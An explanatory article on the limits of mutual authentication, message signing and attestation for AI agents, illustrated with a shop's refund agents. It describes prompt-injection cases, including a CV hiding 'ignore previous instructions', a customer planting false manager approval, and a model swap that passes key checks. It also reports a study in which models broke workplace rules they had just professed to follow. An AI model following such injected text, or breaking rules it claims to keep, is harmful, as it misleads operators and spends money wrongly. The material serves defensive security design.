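# What mutual authentication and message signing can and cannot guarantee between AI agents

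## AI agents, the messages they exchange and the keys that identify them

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, decides what to do and acts through software tools such as an email account, a database or a payment system. Companies increasingly connect their agents so that one can send another a request or a report. The receiving agent needs a reason to act on the message, and operators usually start with two long-established security techniques. In mutual authentication, each end of a connection proves to the other that it holds the secret key for the name it claims. In message signing, the sender attaches a value computed with its secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check which key signed the message and whether the text has changed since. Neither technique shows whether the message is true, whether the sender had any right to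 ask, or whether acting on it will do harm, because an agent still holds its key when an attacker has steered it or it has made a mistake.

### Model, context and runtime

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent, as distinct from a chatbot, by the loop it runs. The agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. For example, an agent filing receipts from a business trip might transcribe each photo, pull out the amount and the vendor, submit the claim, find that a hotel bill exceeds the nightly cap, and then stop to ask whether it may look up the company's expense policy.

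The model itself only takes in text and produces output, usually more text. To use a tool, it writes the tool's name and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software around the model, called the runtime, reads that output, calls the tool, and adds the result to the text for the model's next step. Many engineers call this software the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses that term for the layer that supplies the model with text, connects it to tools and keeps track of the work between steps.

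The context is all the text the model receives when it produces an output. For an agent, that includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, any documents or web pages the agent has fetched, the results of earlier tool calls, and messages from other agents. The runtime assembles all of it into one sequence.

This division matters because the runtime, not the model, usually holds the agent's keys. The runtime checks a signature by arithmetic, so no wording in the message can make an invalid signature pass. Once a message passes, the runtime adds its text to the context, and the model generates a response from everything there. A cryptographic check can therefore control what enters the context, but not how the model responds to it.

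### Why instructions and data run together

In most software, programmers can keep commands separate from data. For example, when a website looks up a customer in a database, the programmer can send the command and the customer's name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command, even if the customer typed one. Language models have no equivalent separation. As David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a model only predicts the next fragment of text from the text so far, and nothing in that process marks one passage as an order and another as material to read.

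Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's context that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. David C gives the example of a recruitment system in which a model scores each CV against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. The candidate needs no password, and no access to the system beyond being able to submit a CV.

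Developers wrap each passage an agent reads in labels that give its source, such as the user or a tool, and train models to give some sources more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these labels determine how a model internally represents a passage's source. They put identical passages under different labels and trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. When they then gave the model text whose style and label disagreed, the classifier's predictions mostly matched the style. It classified text that sounded like a user's request as coming from the user, even when the label marked it as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the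 time where this confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attack on its Claude Opus 5 model in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. These rates are low, but they come from particular tests, and an attacker who can write to an agent for free can keep trying. David C says designers should treat a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. An agent with access to money could clearly become one.

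### How agents exchange messages

Some agents send each other plain emails, but developers want a shared format for regular exchanges, and two open protocols now supply most of the vocabulary for them. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 (Kong, Lin et al., 2025, *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*). MCP connects an agent to tools and data, while A2A lets one agent delegate work to another. An agent commonly uses both, accepting a task over A2A and then calling tools over MCP to complete it.

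An MCP request names the operation, the tool and the values for the tool to work on. Since the July 2026 version, each request is self-contained and doesn't rely on an earlier handshake. In a sample from the release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a program calls a tool named "search" with the query "otters". The request includes the calling program's name, "my-app", which the program fills in itself. Anyone could write the same name there, so a server that needs to identify the caller must do so by other means.

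A2A has more parts because it covers longer jobs between parties that may never have dealt with each other. Ghumare's (2026) developer guide, *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four kinds of object. An Agent Card is a small structured file that gives an agent's name, skills and network address, and specifies how callers must authenticate. A message carries text, files or structured data. A task is the unit of work, with an identifier and a state such as "working", "completed" or "rejected". An artifact is whatever the task produces. In one of Ghumare's examples, a planning agent needs a toll-free driving route to San Francisco airport from another company's agent. The planner reads that agent's card, sends the request as a message, follows the task until it ends, and collects the route.

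The planner learns very little else, because A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. A caller does not see that agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This is sensible between companies, which do not want to show each other their internal systems, but it also means that an agent receiving a claim does not see the context that produced it.

The A2A protocol is no longer experimental. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) lists deployments in financial services, supply chains and mobile phones, and more than 150 organisations back the protocol. Google Cloud and PayPal are building a payments protocol to work alongside it, so that shopping agents can complete purchases with merchants' agents.

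### Keys, signatures and certificates

Any sender can write any name in a message, so agents identify themselves with keys. A key pair consists of two large, mathematically related numbers. The owner keeps one, the private key, secret and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who asks. Working out the private key from the public key would take more computing power than any known attacker has, provided the owner has chosen a sound method and a long enough key.

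To sign a message, the sender's runtime computes a value, called the signature, from the message and the sender's private key. The receiver's runtime then checks the signature using the message and the sender's public key. The check passes only if someone with the private key signed exactly that message, so it fails if an attacker changes "$120" to "$1,200" on the way. Anyone along the route can still read a signed message unless the parties also encrypt it.

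A public key does not show whose it is, so the receiver needs a certificate. This is a short file in which a certificate authority, an organisation that the receiver already trusts for this purpose, signs a statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. Web browsers use certificates to check that they have reached a bank and not an imitation of it, and agents can do the same. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* (2025) advises a calling agent to check the certificate of the agent it has reached against trusted authorities. It also keeps proof of identity out of the message body, which contains only the work to do. The receiving runtime learns who is calling from the connection and from the credentials that accompany the request.

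An attacker can copy a trusted agent's Agent Card and change only the network address, so that callers send their work to the wrong place. The second part of Ghumare's guide describes signing the card as the remedy. The publisher first puts the card into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or ordering don't affect the signature. It then signs the card and attaches the signature, along with a note of which key to use and where to fetch it. A caller puts the card into the same form, checks the signature with that key, and rejects the card if the check fails.

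Verifying the signature on an agent's card detects an altered copy, but it doesn't detect an impostor who writes a new card, signs it with a new key and lists an address for that key, because the new signature is valid. Ghumare therefore advises verifying the signature first and then deciding separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key with the work. The signature also covers only the card, so any request that one agent later sends another needs separate protection.

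Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advises developers to give each agent its own keys and make it a distinct principal, meaning an entity that can hold a key and be named as the source of a statement. If five agents share one key, a receiver can tell that one of the five sent a message but not which one. The guidance also recommends mutual TLS, the common protocol for mutual authentication, for calls between agents.

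### A refund request and four questions

Suppose an online shop runs two agents. The support agent, S, reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and writes replies. The payments agent, P, can send money through the shop's payment system. The shop lets S request refunds of up to $100 on its own and requires a manager's approval for anything larger. S sends P a message asking it to refund $120 on a customer's order and saying that a manager has approved the refund.

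The agencies' guidance describes a similar arrangement. In the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, an agent sorts support tickets and retrieves account details, and the organisation adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier without properly reviewing its access. An attacker takes over that component. The support agent still relies on permissions that nobody has rechecked since start-up, and the attacker moves through it to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

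P, or the people who configure it, face four questions about the $120 request:

1. Did S send this message?
2. Has anyone altered it on the way?
3. Is S entitled to ask for this refund?
4. Is what S says true, and is it safe to act on?

Authentication and signing address the first two. If P's runtime finds that the connection or the signature matches S's key, it has good evidence that the message came from a holder of that key and that the amount is the one the sender wrote. The agencies warn that attackers may spoof, alter or replay messages between agents, and all three attacks fall under the first two. In a replay, an attacker records a real refund request and sends it again the next day with S's valid signature still attached, so P also needs a way to recognise a message it has already accepted.

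Entitlement is a matter of authorisation, the decision whether a principal may cause a particular action. A2A Protocol makes this a separate step after the caller authenticates, and leaves the rules to whoever runs the receiving agent. The rules can be fine-grained. For example, the shop might let S ask about the status of any refund but request new refunds only for orders in S's own queue. In this case the amount is over S's limit, so S is entitled to request the refund only if the manager approved it, and P's only evidence of that approval is a sentence S wrote.

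Whether that sentence is true depends on what happened before S sent it. A manager may have opened the order and approved the refund. The customer may have written "your manager has already agreed to this", and S's model treated it as fact. Or the approval may have been real but for a different order, and S's model applied it to this one. Even a real approval doesn't guarantee that paying is safe, because another agent may have refunded the same order an hour earlier. In all these cases, S's runtime sends P the same words using the same key, and P's checks on the sender and the text give the same result.

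## What mutual TLS and message signatures prove

P's runtime can check in two ways whether S sent the $120 request and whether anyone altered it. It can authenticate the connection the request arrives on, or it can check a signature on the request itself. Both rely on S's private key, but they give P different evidence.

The word "authentication" is often used for four different guarantees. Entity authentication is evidence that a named party is taking part in an exchange now. Data-origin authentication is evidence that a particular message came from a named party at some point. Integrity means that the message received is exactly what that party sent. Freshness means that the message is recent and does not repeat one the receiver has already accepted. Data-origin authentication implies integrity, because an altered message no longer comes from the named party, but it does not imply freshness,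 because a copy of yesterday's refund request still came from S.

### The mutual TLS handshake

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, sets out the current standard, a minor revision of the 2018 text. Usually only the server proves its identity with a certificate, and users log in by other means, such as a password. In mutual TLS the server also asks for the client's certificate. If S's runtime opens a connection to P's, S is the client and P is the server, and the handshake runs as follows:

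1. S picks a secret random number *a* for this connection and computes a public value from it. It sends P that value, 32 random bytes and a list of the cryptographic methods it accepts. P picks its own secret number *b* and replies with its public value and its own random bytes. In the classic version, the public values are *g^a* and *g^b*, reduced modulo a large prime. Each side raises the value it received to the power of its own secret, so both arrive at *g^(ab)*. An eavesdropper sees *g^a* and *g^b* but cannot feasibly compute *g^(ab)* from them. Both sides derive keys from this shared secret and encrypt everything that follows.
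2. P asks for S's certificate and sends its own. It then signs a hash, or short fingerprint, of all the handshake messages so far, using the private key that matches its certificate. P ends with a "Finished" message, a check value computed from the same messages and a key derived from the shared secret.
3. S verifies all of this. It then sends its own certificate, its own signature over the handshake and its own "Finished" message, and P verifies those.
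4. Both sides derive a new pair of keys, one for each direction, and use them to encrypt the requests and replies.

After the first step, S shares a secret with someone but doesn't know who. The signatures let S identify the other party because they cover the handshake messages. Suppose an attacker sits between S and P and runs a separate key exchange with each. The attacker can forward P's certificate to S, since certificates are public. But P signed the public values it exchanged with the attacker, and S received different ones, so P's signature fails S's check. A signature recorded from an earlier handshake also fails, because S sends new random bytes each time. Each side also adds a fixed label, "client" or "server", to what it signs, so an attacker can't pass off a signature S made as a client as one it made as a server.

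S's runtime then sends the refund request in one or more encrypted records of up to 16,384 bytes each. The encryption detects changes to a record, and both runtimes count the records from zero and use the count in the encryption. If an attacker alters, repeats or reorders a record, decryption fails and P's runtime closes the connection. The handshake gives P entity authentication, and the encryption gives P data-origin authentication and integrity for each record that follows.

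If S sends no certificate, or one that P cannot accept, the TLS standard lets P either end the connection or continue and treat S as unauthenticated. S cannot tell from TLS alone which P has done. An operator who configures P to request client certificates but not require them may think the agents use mutual TLS while P still answers anonymous callers.

Resumed connections also give weaker evidence. S can reconnect using a secret from an earlier session, and neither side signs anything new. Each secret lasts at most seven days, but P can keep issuing new ones. Rescorla recommends a limit on their total lifetime, partly because the operator may have revoked S's certificate since S last signed. A resuming client can also send data in its first message, before P has contributed anything random to the new connection. An attacker can copy this "early data" and deliver it again on another connection.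 Rescorla warns that this could duplicate purchases or money transfers, and a refund request is also unsafe to repeat. Rescorla forbids applications to use early data unless their designers have specified which messages are safe to repeat.

### Lowe's levels of agreement

A protocol designer who says that P has "authenticated" S could mean several things. Lowe (1997), in *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification*, ranked the main meanings from weakest to strongest. Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, in *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement*, write them as formulas about two events. In the refund example, Running(S, P, *n*) means that S has completed its part of a run that it believes is with P, using the data *n*. Commit(P, S, *n*) means that P has finished a run that it believes was with S, using the data *n*. Each level specifies what must have happened whenever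 P commits.

| Level | If Commit(P, S, *n*) occurs, then | What P can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Aliveness | Running(S, *x*, *m*) occurs for some *x* and *m* | S has run the protocol, perhaps with another agent and about another matter |
| Weak agreement | Running(S, P, *m*) occurs for some *m* | S has run the protocol with P, perhaps about another refund |
| Non-injective agreement | Running(S, P, *n*) occurs | S sent P this request, but P may be accepting it for a second time |
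| Injective agreement | Running(S, P, *n*) occurs, and no other Commit has the same *n* | S sent P this request, and P is accepting it only once |

An agent that pays out money needs injective agreement. With only non-injective agreement, an attacker could record one real request for a $120 refund and replay it every day to collect the money again.

Ordinary one-way TLS does not fit neatly into Lowe's list because the server never learns who the client is. The two sides agree on all the data but cannot agree on both names. Wilson and colleagues therefore add one-way versions of the two strongest levels. They note that an earlier formal verification of a TLS 1.3 draft established only the one-way non-injective version, so it did not prove that replay is impossible. They do not suggest that replay attacks on TLS actually work. In mutual TLS, the handshake also includes the client's certificate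 and signature, so the server can verify the client's name too.

All four formulas cover only what happens within the protocol. If the data *n* includes the sentence "a manager has approved this refund", injective agreement guarantees only that S and P have the same sentence and that P accepts it once.

### Signing and checking one request

A message signature protects the request itself, whichever connections carry it. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) defines a standard way to sign requests sent over HTTP, the web's basic request protocol, which agents also commonly use.

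Suppose S's runtime puts the order number, the amount and the sentence about the manager in the body of an HTTP request. It first computes a digest of the body with a hash function such as SHA-256, which reduces any text to 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 digest. The runtime puts the digest in a header field, then writes out the parts of the request it wants to protect, one per line and in a fixed format. Backman and colleagues call the result the signature base. For the refund it might look like this, with the long values shortened:

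```
"@method": POST
"@authority": payments.example
"@path": /refunds
"content-digest": sha-256=:X48E9q...:
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path"
  "content-digest");created=1796464800;expires=1796465100;
  nonce="b7f2...";keyid="support-agent"
```

The first three lines specify the kind of request and the intended receiver. The last entry lists the parts the signature covers and gives the time of signing, an expiry time five minutes later, a nonce (a random value the sender uses only once) and the name of the key. The runtime signs the whole text with S's private key and attaches the signature and the last entry to the request.

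When the request arrives, P's runtime works through these checks:

1. It confirms that the signature covers every part the shop requires and that the request has not expired.
2. It looks up the named key and decides whether to trust that key for refund requests.
3. It rebuilds the signature base from the request it received, and verifies the signature against that text with S's public key.
4. It computes the digest of the body it received and compares it with the digest in the header.
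5. It looks for the nonce among those it has already accepted. If the nonce is new, it stores it and accepts the request.

The signature covers only the digest in the header. Backman and colleagues warn that if a developer leaves out the fourth check, an attacker could replace the body, leave the old digest in place and still pass. A developer could easily leave it out, because the signature has already passed by that point.

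An HTTP request may change legitimately in transit, for example when a relay reorders the header fields or converts the request to another version of HTTP. The receiver therefore rebuilds the signature base in a fixed format, so that both sides arrive at the same text. But the signature protects the integrity of only the parts the sender chose to cover. A signature that covers no parts would be valid on any request an attacker attached it to.

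Covering the address protects against misdirection. If an attacker forwards S's request to the shop's payroll service, that service rebuilds the base with its own address in the second line, and the signature check fails. JSON Web Signature, another common format, doesn't cover the address automatically. It signs a single block of data, which must arrive unchanged. To protect the address, the sender has to copy it into the block, and the receiver has to compare that copy with the address actually used.

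### What counts as a forgery

Cryptographers usually require a signature scheme to meet a definition called existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack, or EUF-CMA. They state it as a game between a signer and an attacker:

1. The signer generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker chooses messages *m₁*, *m₂*, …, *m_q*, one at a time, and the signer returns a valid signature on each.
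3. The attacker produces a message *m\** and a signature. The attacker wins if the signature is valid for *m\** and *m\** is not one of the messages the signer has already signed.

A scheme meets the definition if every attacker with feasible computing power has only a negligible chance of winning. "Negligible" means that the chance shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the keys get longer. This standard is demanding because the attacker may study as many real signatures as it has time to request, and it wins even if *m\** is gibberish.

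Replaying an old message with its original signature doesn't count as a forgery, which is why P needs the nonce and the expiry time. Persuading the signer to sign a message the attacker chose doesn't count either. That second exclusion matters little for a device that signs only what a careful clerk types into it, but it matters for S, whose runtime signs text that a language model wrote after reading customers' emails. If a customer gets S's model to write "a manager has approved this refund" and the runtime signs it, the result is a requested signature under the game's rules, not a forgery.

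### The assumptions behind both tools

Both tools assume that only S's runtime can use S's key. A thief with a copy can open connections and sign requests as S, and P's checks will pass. Rescorla states that TLS gives no security for handshakes that take place after an attacker has obtained the other party's long-term key. Still, the thief cannot use S's key to impersonate P to S, or to decrypt earlier sessions whose temporary keys the runtimes have erased. Operators can also replace keys regularly, so a stolen one soon stops working.

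P must also connect the key to the right name, because an impostor can produce a valid signature with a new key, as on an Agent Card. Backman and colleagues let the receiver decide which keys to accept for which purpose, and TLS leaves the interpretation of certificates to application designers. If a certificate authority gives an attacker a certificate in S's name, every later check will accept the attacker as S.

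The code that checks the message and the code that acts on it must read it the same way. Suppose P accepts refund amounts in either the web address or the body of the request, and S signs only the address, which contains "amount=120". An attacker adds a body containing "amount=1200". The signature remains valid because it doesn't cover the body. Some web frameworks merge values from the two places, so the refund code may use $1,200. Backman and colleagues describe this kind of substitution, and recommend signing the body as well and having the checking code and the acting code take values from the same place.

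To recognise a repeated message, P must store each nonce at least until the request that carried it expires. If P receives 100 signed requests a second and accepts each for five minutes, it has to store about 30,000 nonces, which is easy for one computer. Catching repeats is harder when the shop runs several copies of P, because an attacker can send the same request to two of them, and both will accept it unless they share their records. The standard makes the nonce optional, so the shop has to require it.

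Even then, P can recognise only repeated messages, so it can't detect a repeated refund requested in a new message. If P's reply gets lost and S's runtime creates a new request for the same refund, that request has a new nonce and signature and passes every check. P can avoid paying twice if each refund has its own identifier and P records which refunds it has paid.

Finally, someone has to make sure that the check runs. A request with a bad signature is still a readable HTTP request, so a program can process it while ignoring the verification result. Developers sometimes turn verification off while debugging and forget to turn it back on. Tests that use only good signatures will not reveal this, so Backman and colleagues advise testing with bad ones too.

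### Messages that pass through a queue

TLS protects data between the two ends of one connection. Agents often communicate through an intermediary, such as a queue, which stores messages until the receiver is ready for them. S then has one TLS connection to the queue and P has another. The queue service decrypts S's request when it arrives, stores it, and encrypts it again for P. P's handshake authenticates the queue service but gives P no information about S.

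Anyone who can write to the queue can therefore change $120 to $1,200 while the request waits there, or add a new request in S's name, without causing an error in either TLS connection. The queue service may encrypt stored messages, but that protects them only from people who lack access to the queue. Gateways that end the TLS connection at the edge of a company's network create the same gap, as do the devices some companies use to read their employees' traffic.

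The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* rates the risk of leaving these messages unprotected as high. It recommends that the sending agent sign each message and send the signature with it through the queue, and that the receiving agent verify the signature before acting on the message. The private key can stay in a separate key management service that signs for the agent. An attacker who breaks into the agent's runtime may then be able to request signatures but can't copy the key.

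AWS considers TLS with ordinary caller authentication typically sufficient, without message signatures, when two agents communicate directly within one trust zone (a group of systems that the operator protects to the same standard). This seems reasonable for S and P if they connect directly and the shop doesn't need to prove anything to an outsider. Signing adds keys to manage and more code that can go wrong.

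AWS advises operators to create a separate signing key for each trust zone, and also promises proof of which specific agent sent a message. But if the agents in a zone share its key, a valid signature identifies only the zone, so S still needs its own signing key.

Signed messages still need TLS. Without encryption, an interceptor can read the customer's details and copy the signed message to replay it. TLS hides both the content and the signature from outsiders, while the signature lets the recipient detect tampering on parts of the route that TLS doesn't cover.

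### Why mutual TLS does not provide non-repudiation

Non-repudiation is evidence that convinces a third party that a given key signed a given message. It matters most when the two agents belong to different companies. Suppose S now belongs to a marketplace that sells the shop's goods. The shop's agent P pays out $1,200 and bills the marketplace, but the marketplace says S asked for only $120. An arbitrator has to decide between them.

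The six-agency guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 advises developers to authenticate all calls between agents with mutual TLS "to ensure non-repudiation". This is a mistake. Mutual TLS can convince P that S sent a request, but it gives P nothing that would convince the arbitrator.

S and P share the keys that protect their traffic. S encrypts its request with the key for traffic from S to P, and P uses the same key to decrypt and check it. Anyone who has that key can also create records with it. P could write its own request for $1,200, encrypt it with S's traffic key and the correct record number, and give the result to the arbitrator along with all the keys. The arbitrator could not distinguish it from a record that S had made. A real record from S is therefore good evidence only to P, which knows that it did not forge the record.

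S did create one real signature during the handshake, and the arbitrator can verify it. S signed before sending any request, and the signature covers only the handshake messages. It shows that someone with S's key opened a connection, but it would be the same whether S then asked for $120, $1,200 or nothing.

Protocol designers have known about this gap for years. An expired draft submitted to the IETF, the organisation that publishes the TLS standard, described a non-repudiation service as "missing from the protocol" and proposed an extension to add one. *ROSEN* (2021) proposed another design and criticised earlier ones for making a party provide evidence for everything it sent in a session, when it might want to do so only for some messages.

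The agencies may have had the weaker goal of letting an organisation trace each call to a particular agent afterwards. Mutual TLS helps with that, because P's runtime can log the certificate name with every request. This may be enough within one company that trusts the log. But the evidence is then the log, which is only as reliable as its protection against editing.

A message signature can settle the dispute because P never has S's private key. P keeps the signature and the full request, including its body, and the arbitrator repeats P's checks with S's public key. If the signature is valid for the $1,200 request, P could not have forged it. This requires S to sign with a public/private key pair. The HTTP standard also allows both sides to share one secret key, but then the receiver can create valid signatures, just as it can create TLS records.

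Even with a proper signature, the marketplace may claim that a thief had S's key at the time. The arbitrator will want to know when the marketplace reported the theft and whether S's certificate was still valid when the request was signed. But the signer enters the time in the signature, so a thief could enter an earlier date. An independent record of when the request arrived would make a false date much harder to hide.

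### Which attacks each tool stops

The table assumes that S's key is secret and that P connects it to the right name.

| Attack | Mutual TLS | Message signature |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation: someone without S's key sends a request in S's name | Stops it on a direct connection, if P requires a client certificate | Stops it on any route, if P rejects unsigned requests |
| Tampering: someone changes the amount on the way | Stops it between the two ends of a connection, but not in a queue or relay | Stops it on any route, for the parts that the signature covers |
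| Replay: someone sends a copy of an old request | Stops it if the agents connect directly and do not use early data | Stops it only if P checks the expiry time and remembers nonces |
| Later denial: S's operator says that S never sent the request | Does not stop it | Gives a third party evidence against the denial, unless the operator can show that someone else had the key |

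## What an agent's cryptographic identity refers to

When P's runtime verifies S's signature, the result is evidence that someone used a particular private key. A certificate links that key to the name "support agent", and the shop decides what the name covers. It could issue one key for the whole company, one for each running program, one for each version of the model, or a new one for every conversation or refund. A key that changes with the model would let P notice an update, and a key issued for a single refund would be of little use to a thief once that refund was complete.

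Most deployed systems issue a key to a running program, which engineers call a workload. The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. It defines an agent as a workload that repeatedly calls a language model and tools, and it requires each agent to have exactly one identifier. The identifier does not cover the model, which is a separate service that the agent calls. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft as a starting point for its own.

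Some researchers attach identity to a person or a record instead. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ties each tool call to the person who most recently authorised the session. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) suggests that a language agent's identity could be a signed record of its prompts and memories, so the identity would continue even if the operator replaced the model. The paper does not give a detailed design for such agents.

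### How a running program gets its key

SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identity, and SPIRE is a widely used program that implements it. SPIRE has a central server that issues certificates and a helper program on each machine. (Its documentation calls the helper an "agent", but no AI is involved.) Following SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, S would get its key like this:

1. An administrator registers a name for S, along with the properties that a process must have to receive it. These might be a particular user account and file path.
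2. The helper on S's machine starts up and proves to the server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, for example, it sends the server an identity document from Amazon, and the server checks the document with Amazon.
3. The server sends the helper the names that programs on this machine may use. The helper generates a key pair for each name, and the server signs the certificates.
4. S's runtime starts and asks the helper for an identity. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is asking and looks up its properties.
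5. If the properties match the registered ones, the helper gives S's runtime the certificate and private key.

S's runtime can now open mutual TLS connections and sign requests without anyone having stored a password for it in a file. SPIFFE describes the fourth step as answering "Who is this process?" The answer depends on where the process runs and how the operator started it, and CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* describes the checks the same way. The checks don't cover the model, its instructions or its memory. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that an agent can hold a correctly issued SPIFFE certificate while running a compromised model.

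Any process with the registered properties gets the same name, so if the shop runs five copies of S, P may be unable to tell them apart, even if one has loaded a damaged memory file.

### Who holds the key

The runtime normally holds the key. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to it, because an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model disclose it. This rule is sensible because it prevents an attacker who can only influence what the model writes from stealing the key and using it on another machine.

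The runtime still signs whatever the model writes. P can trace the sentence about the manager's approval to S's runtime, but cannot tell whether the sentence came from the customer's email, the database record or a model error.

### When the key stays the same and the agent changes

P's checks pass in every case below, as long as nobody has revoked the key. For the table, we assume that the name on the certificate refers to S as a workload. The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions to the model.

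| What has happened | Is the identity still correct? | Has S's behaviour changed? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop replaces S's model with a newer one | Yes, though it would be wrong if the key stood for a model version | Possibly |
| Someone changes the system prompt | Yes, even if an attacker made the change | Probably |
| An attacker adds a false entry to S's memory | Yes | Yes, whenever the entry influences S, perhaps weeks later |
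| S starts a sub-agent that signs with S's key | Only if the name covers everything S starts | Not necessarily, but the sub-agent has its own instructions and context |
| A thief uses S's key in another program | No | No, S may be working normally |
| S reads a hostile web page | Yes | Possibly, while the text or its effects remain in S's context |

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the first case in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They gave three models the same description of a rule-following assistant and the same three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. Each model then chose between options in workplace compliance scenarios, and the researchers challenged its choice. After the challenge, Gemma 4 complied with the rules in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 93.8%.

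These differences are small. Kang and colleagues count the two involving Gemma as significant, but the 95% interval for one runs from 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons. Before seeing a scenario, every model in every run expressed a strong commitment to the rules, even in runs where it later broke them. So if P asked S whether it still follows the refund policy, P could not learn from the answer whether an update had changed S.

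In the same experiment, Kang and colleagues removed the added description and memories. Gemma's compliance fell by 5.8 points, while the other two models' compliance hardly changed. An operator who has tested a change to a prompt or memory on one model can't assume it will have the same effect on another.

SPIRE may not give a sub-agent its own identity. If the sub-agent runs inside S's process, SPIRE's helper has no separate process to identify. If it runs in a separate process with the same user account and file path as S, it still receives S's name. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may start sub-agents in ways their operators do not always see. They advise making every agent a distinct principal, so the shop would have to start each sub-agent with properties that SPIRE can distinguish, and register those properties. The agencies also want delegations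 to have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation can give P evidence of which software S's machine is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe the general design, which has three main roles. The attester is the system that produces evidence about itself, in this case S's machine. The verifier evaluates the evidence, and the relying party uses the result to make a decision. Here the relying party is P, and a typical exchange would go as follows:

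1. As S's machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before running it. Code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, that program measures the operating system, and the operating system measures S's runtime.
2. Protected hardware signs these measurements, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. To bind S's own key to the measured software, the signed evidence also includes S's public key. A fresh random number from the verifier prevents anyone from reusing old evidence.
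3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values, such as the hashes of software versions the shop has approved.
4. P receives the result and applies its own policy. For example, it might refuse refund requests from an outdated version of the runtime.

The result can reach P in two ways. In the "passport" model, S gets the result from the verifier and presents it to P. In the "background-check" model, S gives P the evidence, and P sends it to the verifier, which returns the result.

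Remote attestation makes a stolen key harder to use, because a thief's machine would normally produce different measurements. It can also reveal changes to S's runtime. But Birkholz and colleagues write that attestation shows that a system is in a good state "for some value of 'good'". For ordinary software, running the approved code is a fairly useful definition of "good", because engineers can test how that code handles its inputs. The definition is less useful for a language model, whose behaviour depends much more on the text it receives.

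A model with weights *w* (the numbers it learned in training) produces an output *y* with probability *p_w*(*y* | *c*), where the context *c* includes the system prompt *s*, the memory *h*, and the documents and messages *d* for the current task. Measuring the runtime's code does not measure *w*, *s*, *h* or *d*. A more thorough scheme could also hash *w* and *s* and compare the hashes with approved values. S's machine could hash *h* and *d* too, but they change from task to task, so the verifier would have nothing to compare those hashes with. Nobody approved the customer's email in advance, for example. If S reads a hostile web page, the page becomes part of *d*, and every measurement of *w*, *s* and the runtime still matches.

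### Attesting prompts, models and guardrails

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) extends attestation to the agent's configuration. The sender's certificate authority records the approved model, tools and system prompt in the agent's identity token. Each request then carries a signed report of what the agent is running now, and the receiver compares the report with the record.

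Tests of a simplified version covered 14 kinds of attack and used five models as agents. When an agent's model was secretly replaced, the key and certificate checks stopped none of the attempts, because the key and certificate stayed the same. The configuration check stopped all of them. It also stopped every attempt to use an altered system prompt. With no defences, 27% of those attempts failed, because the model sometimes refused by itself. Prompt injection failed about as often with no defences (51% of attempts) as with all of them (52%).

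The perfect scores come from a test that ran all the organisations inside one program, which compared the current configuration with the approved one and reported the result accurately. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released, the report comes from the sending agent's own host, so an attacker who controls that host can falsify it. The scores do not measure resistance to this attack.

Many agents also use models that run on another company's servers. S's machine can then attest which service it called but not which weights produced the answer. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) proposes running fixed test tasks through a coding agent and comparing its behaviour with records from known models. This gives evidence about which model is answering but does not prove which weights the service runs, and some tests end with the verdict "unknown". *AI Identity* (2026) describes a stronger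 method, SVIP, for attesting that a specific model produced a specific output. Even then, the right model may have produced a harmful request after reading hostile text.

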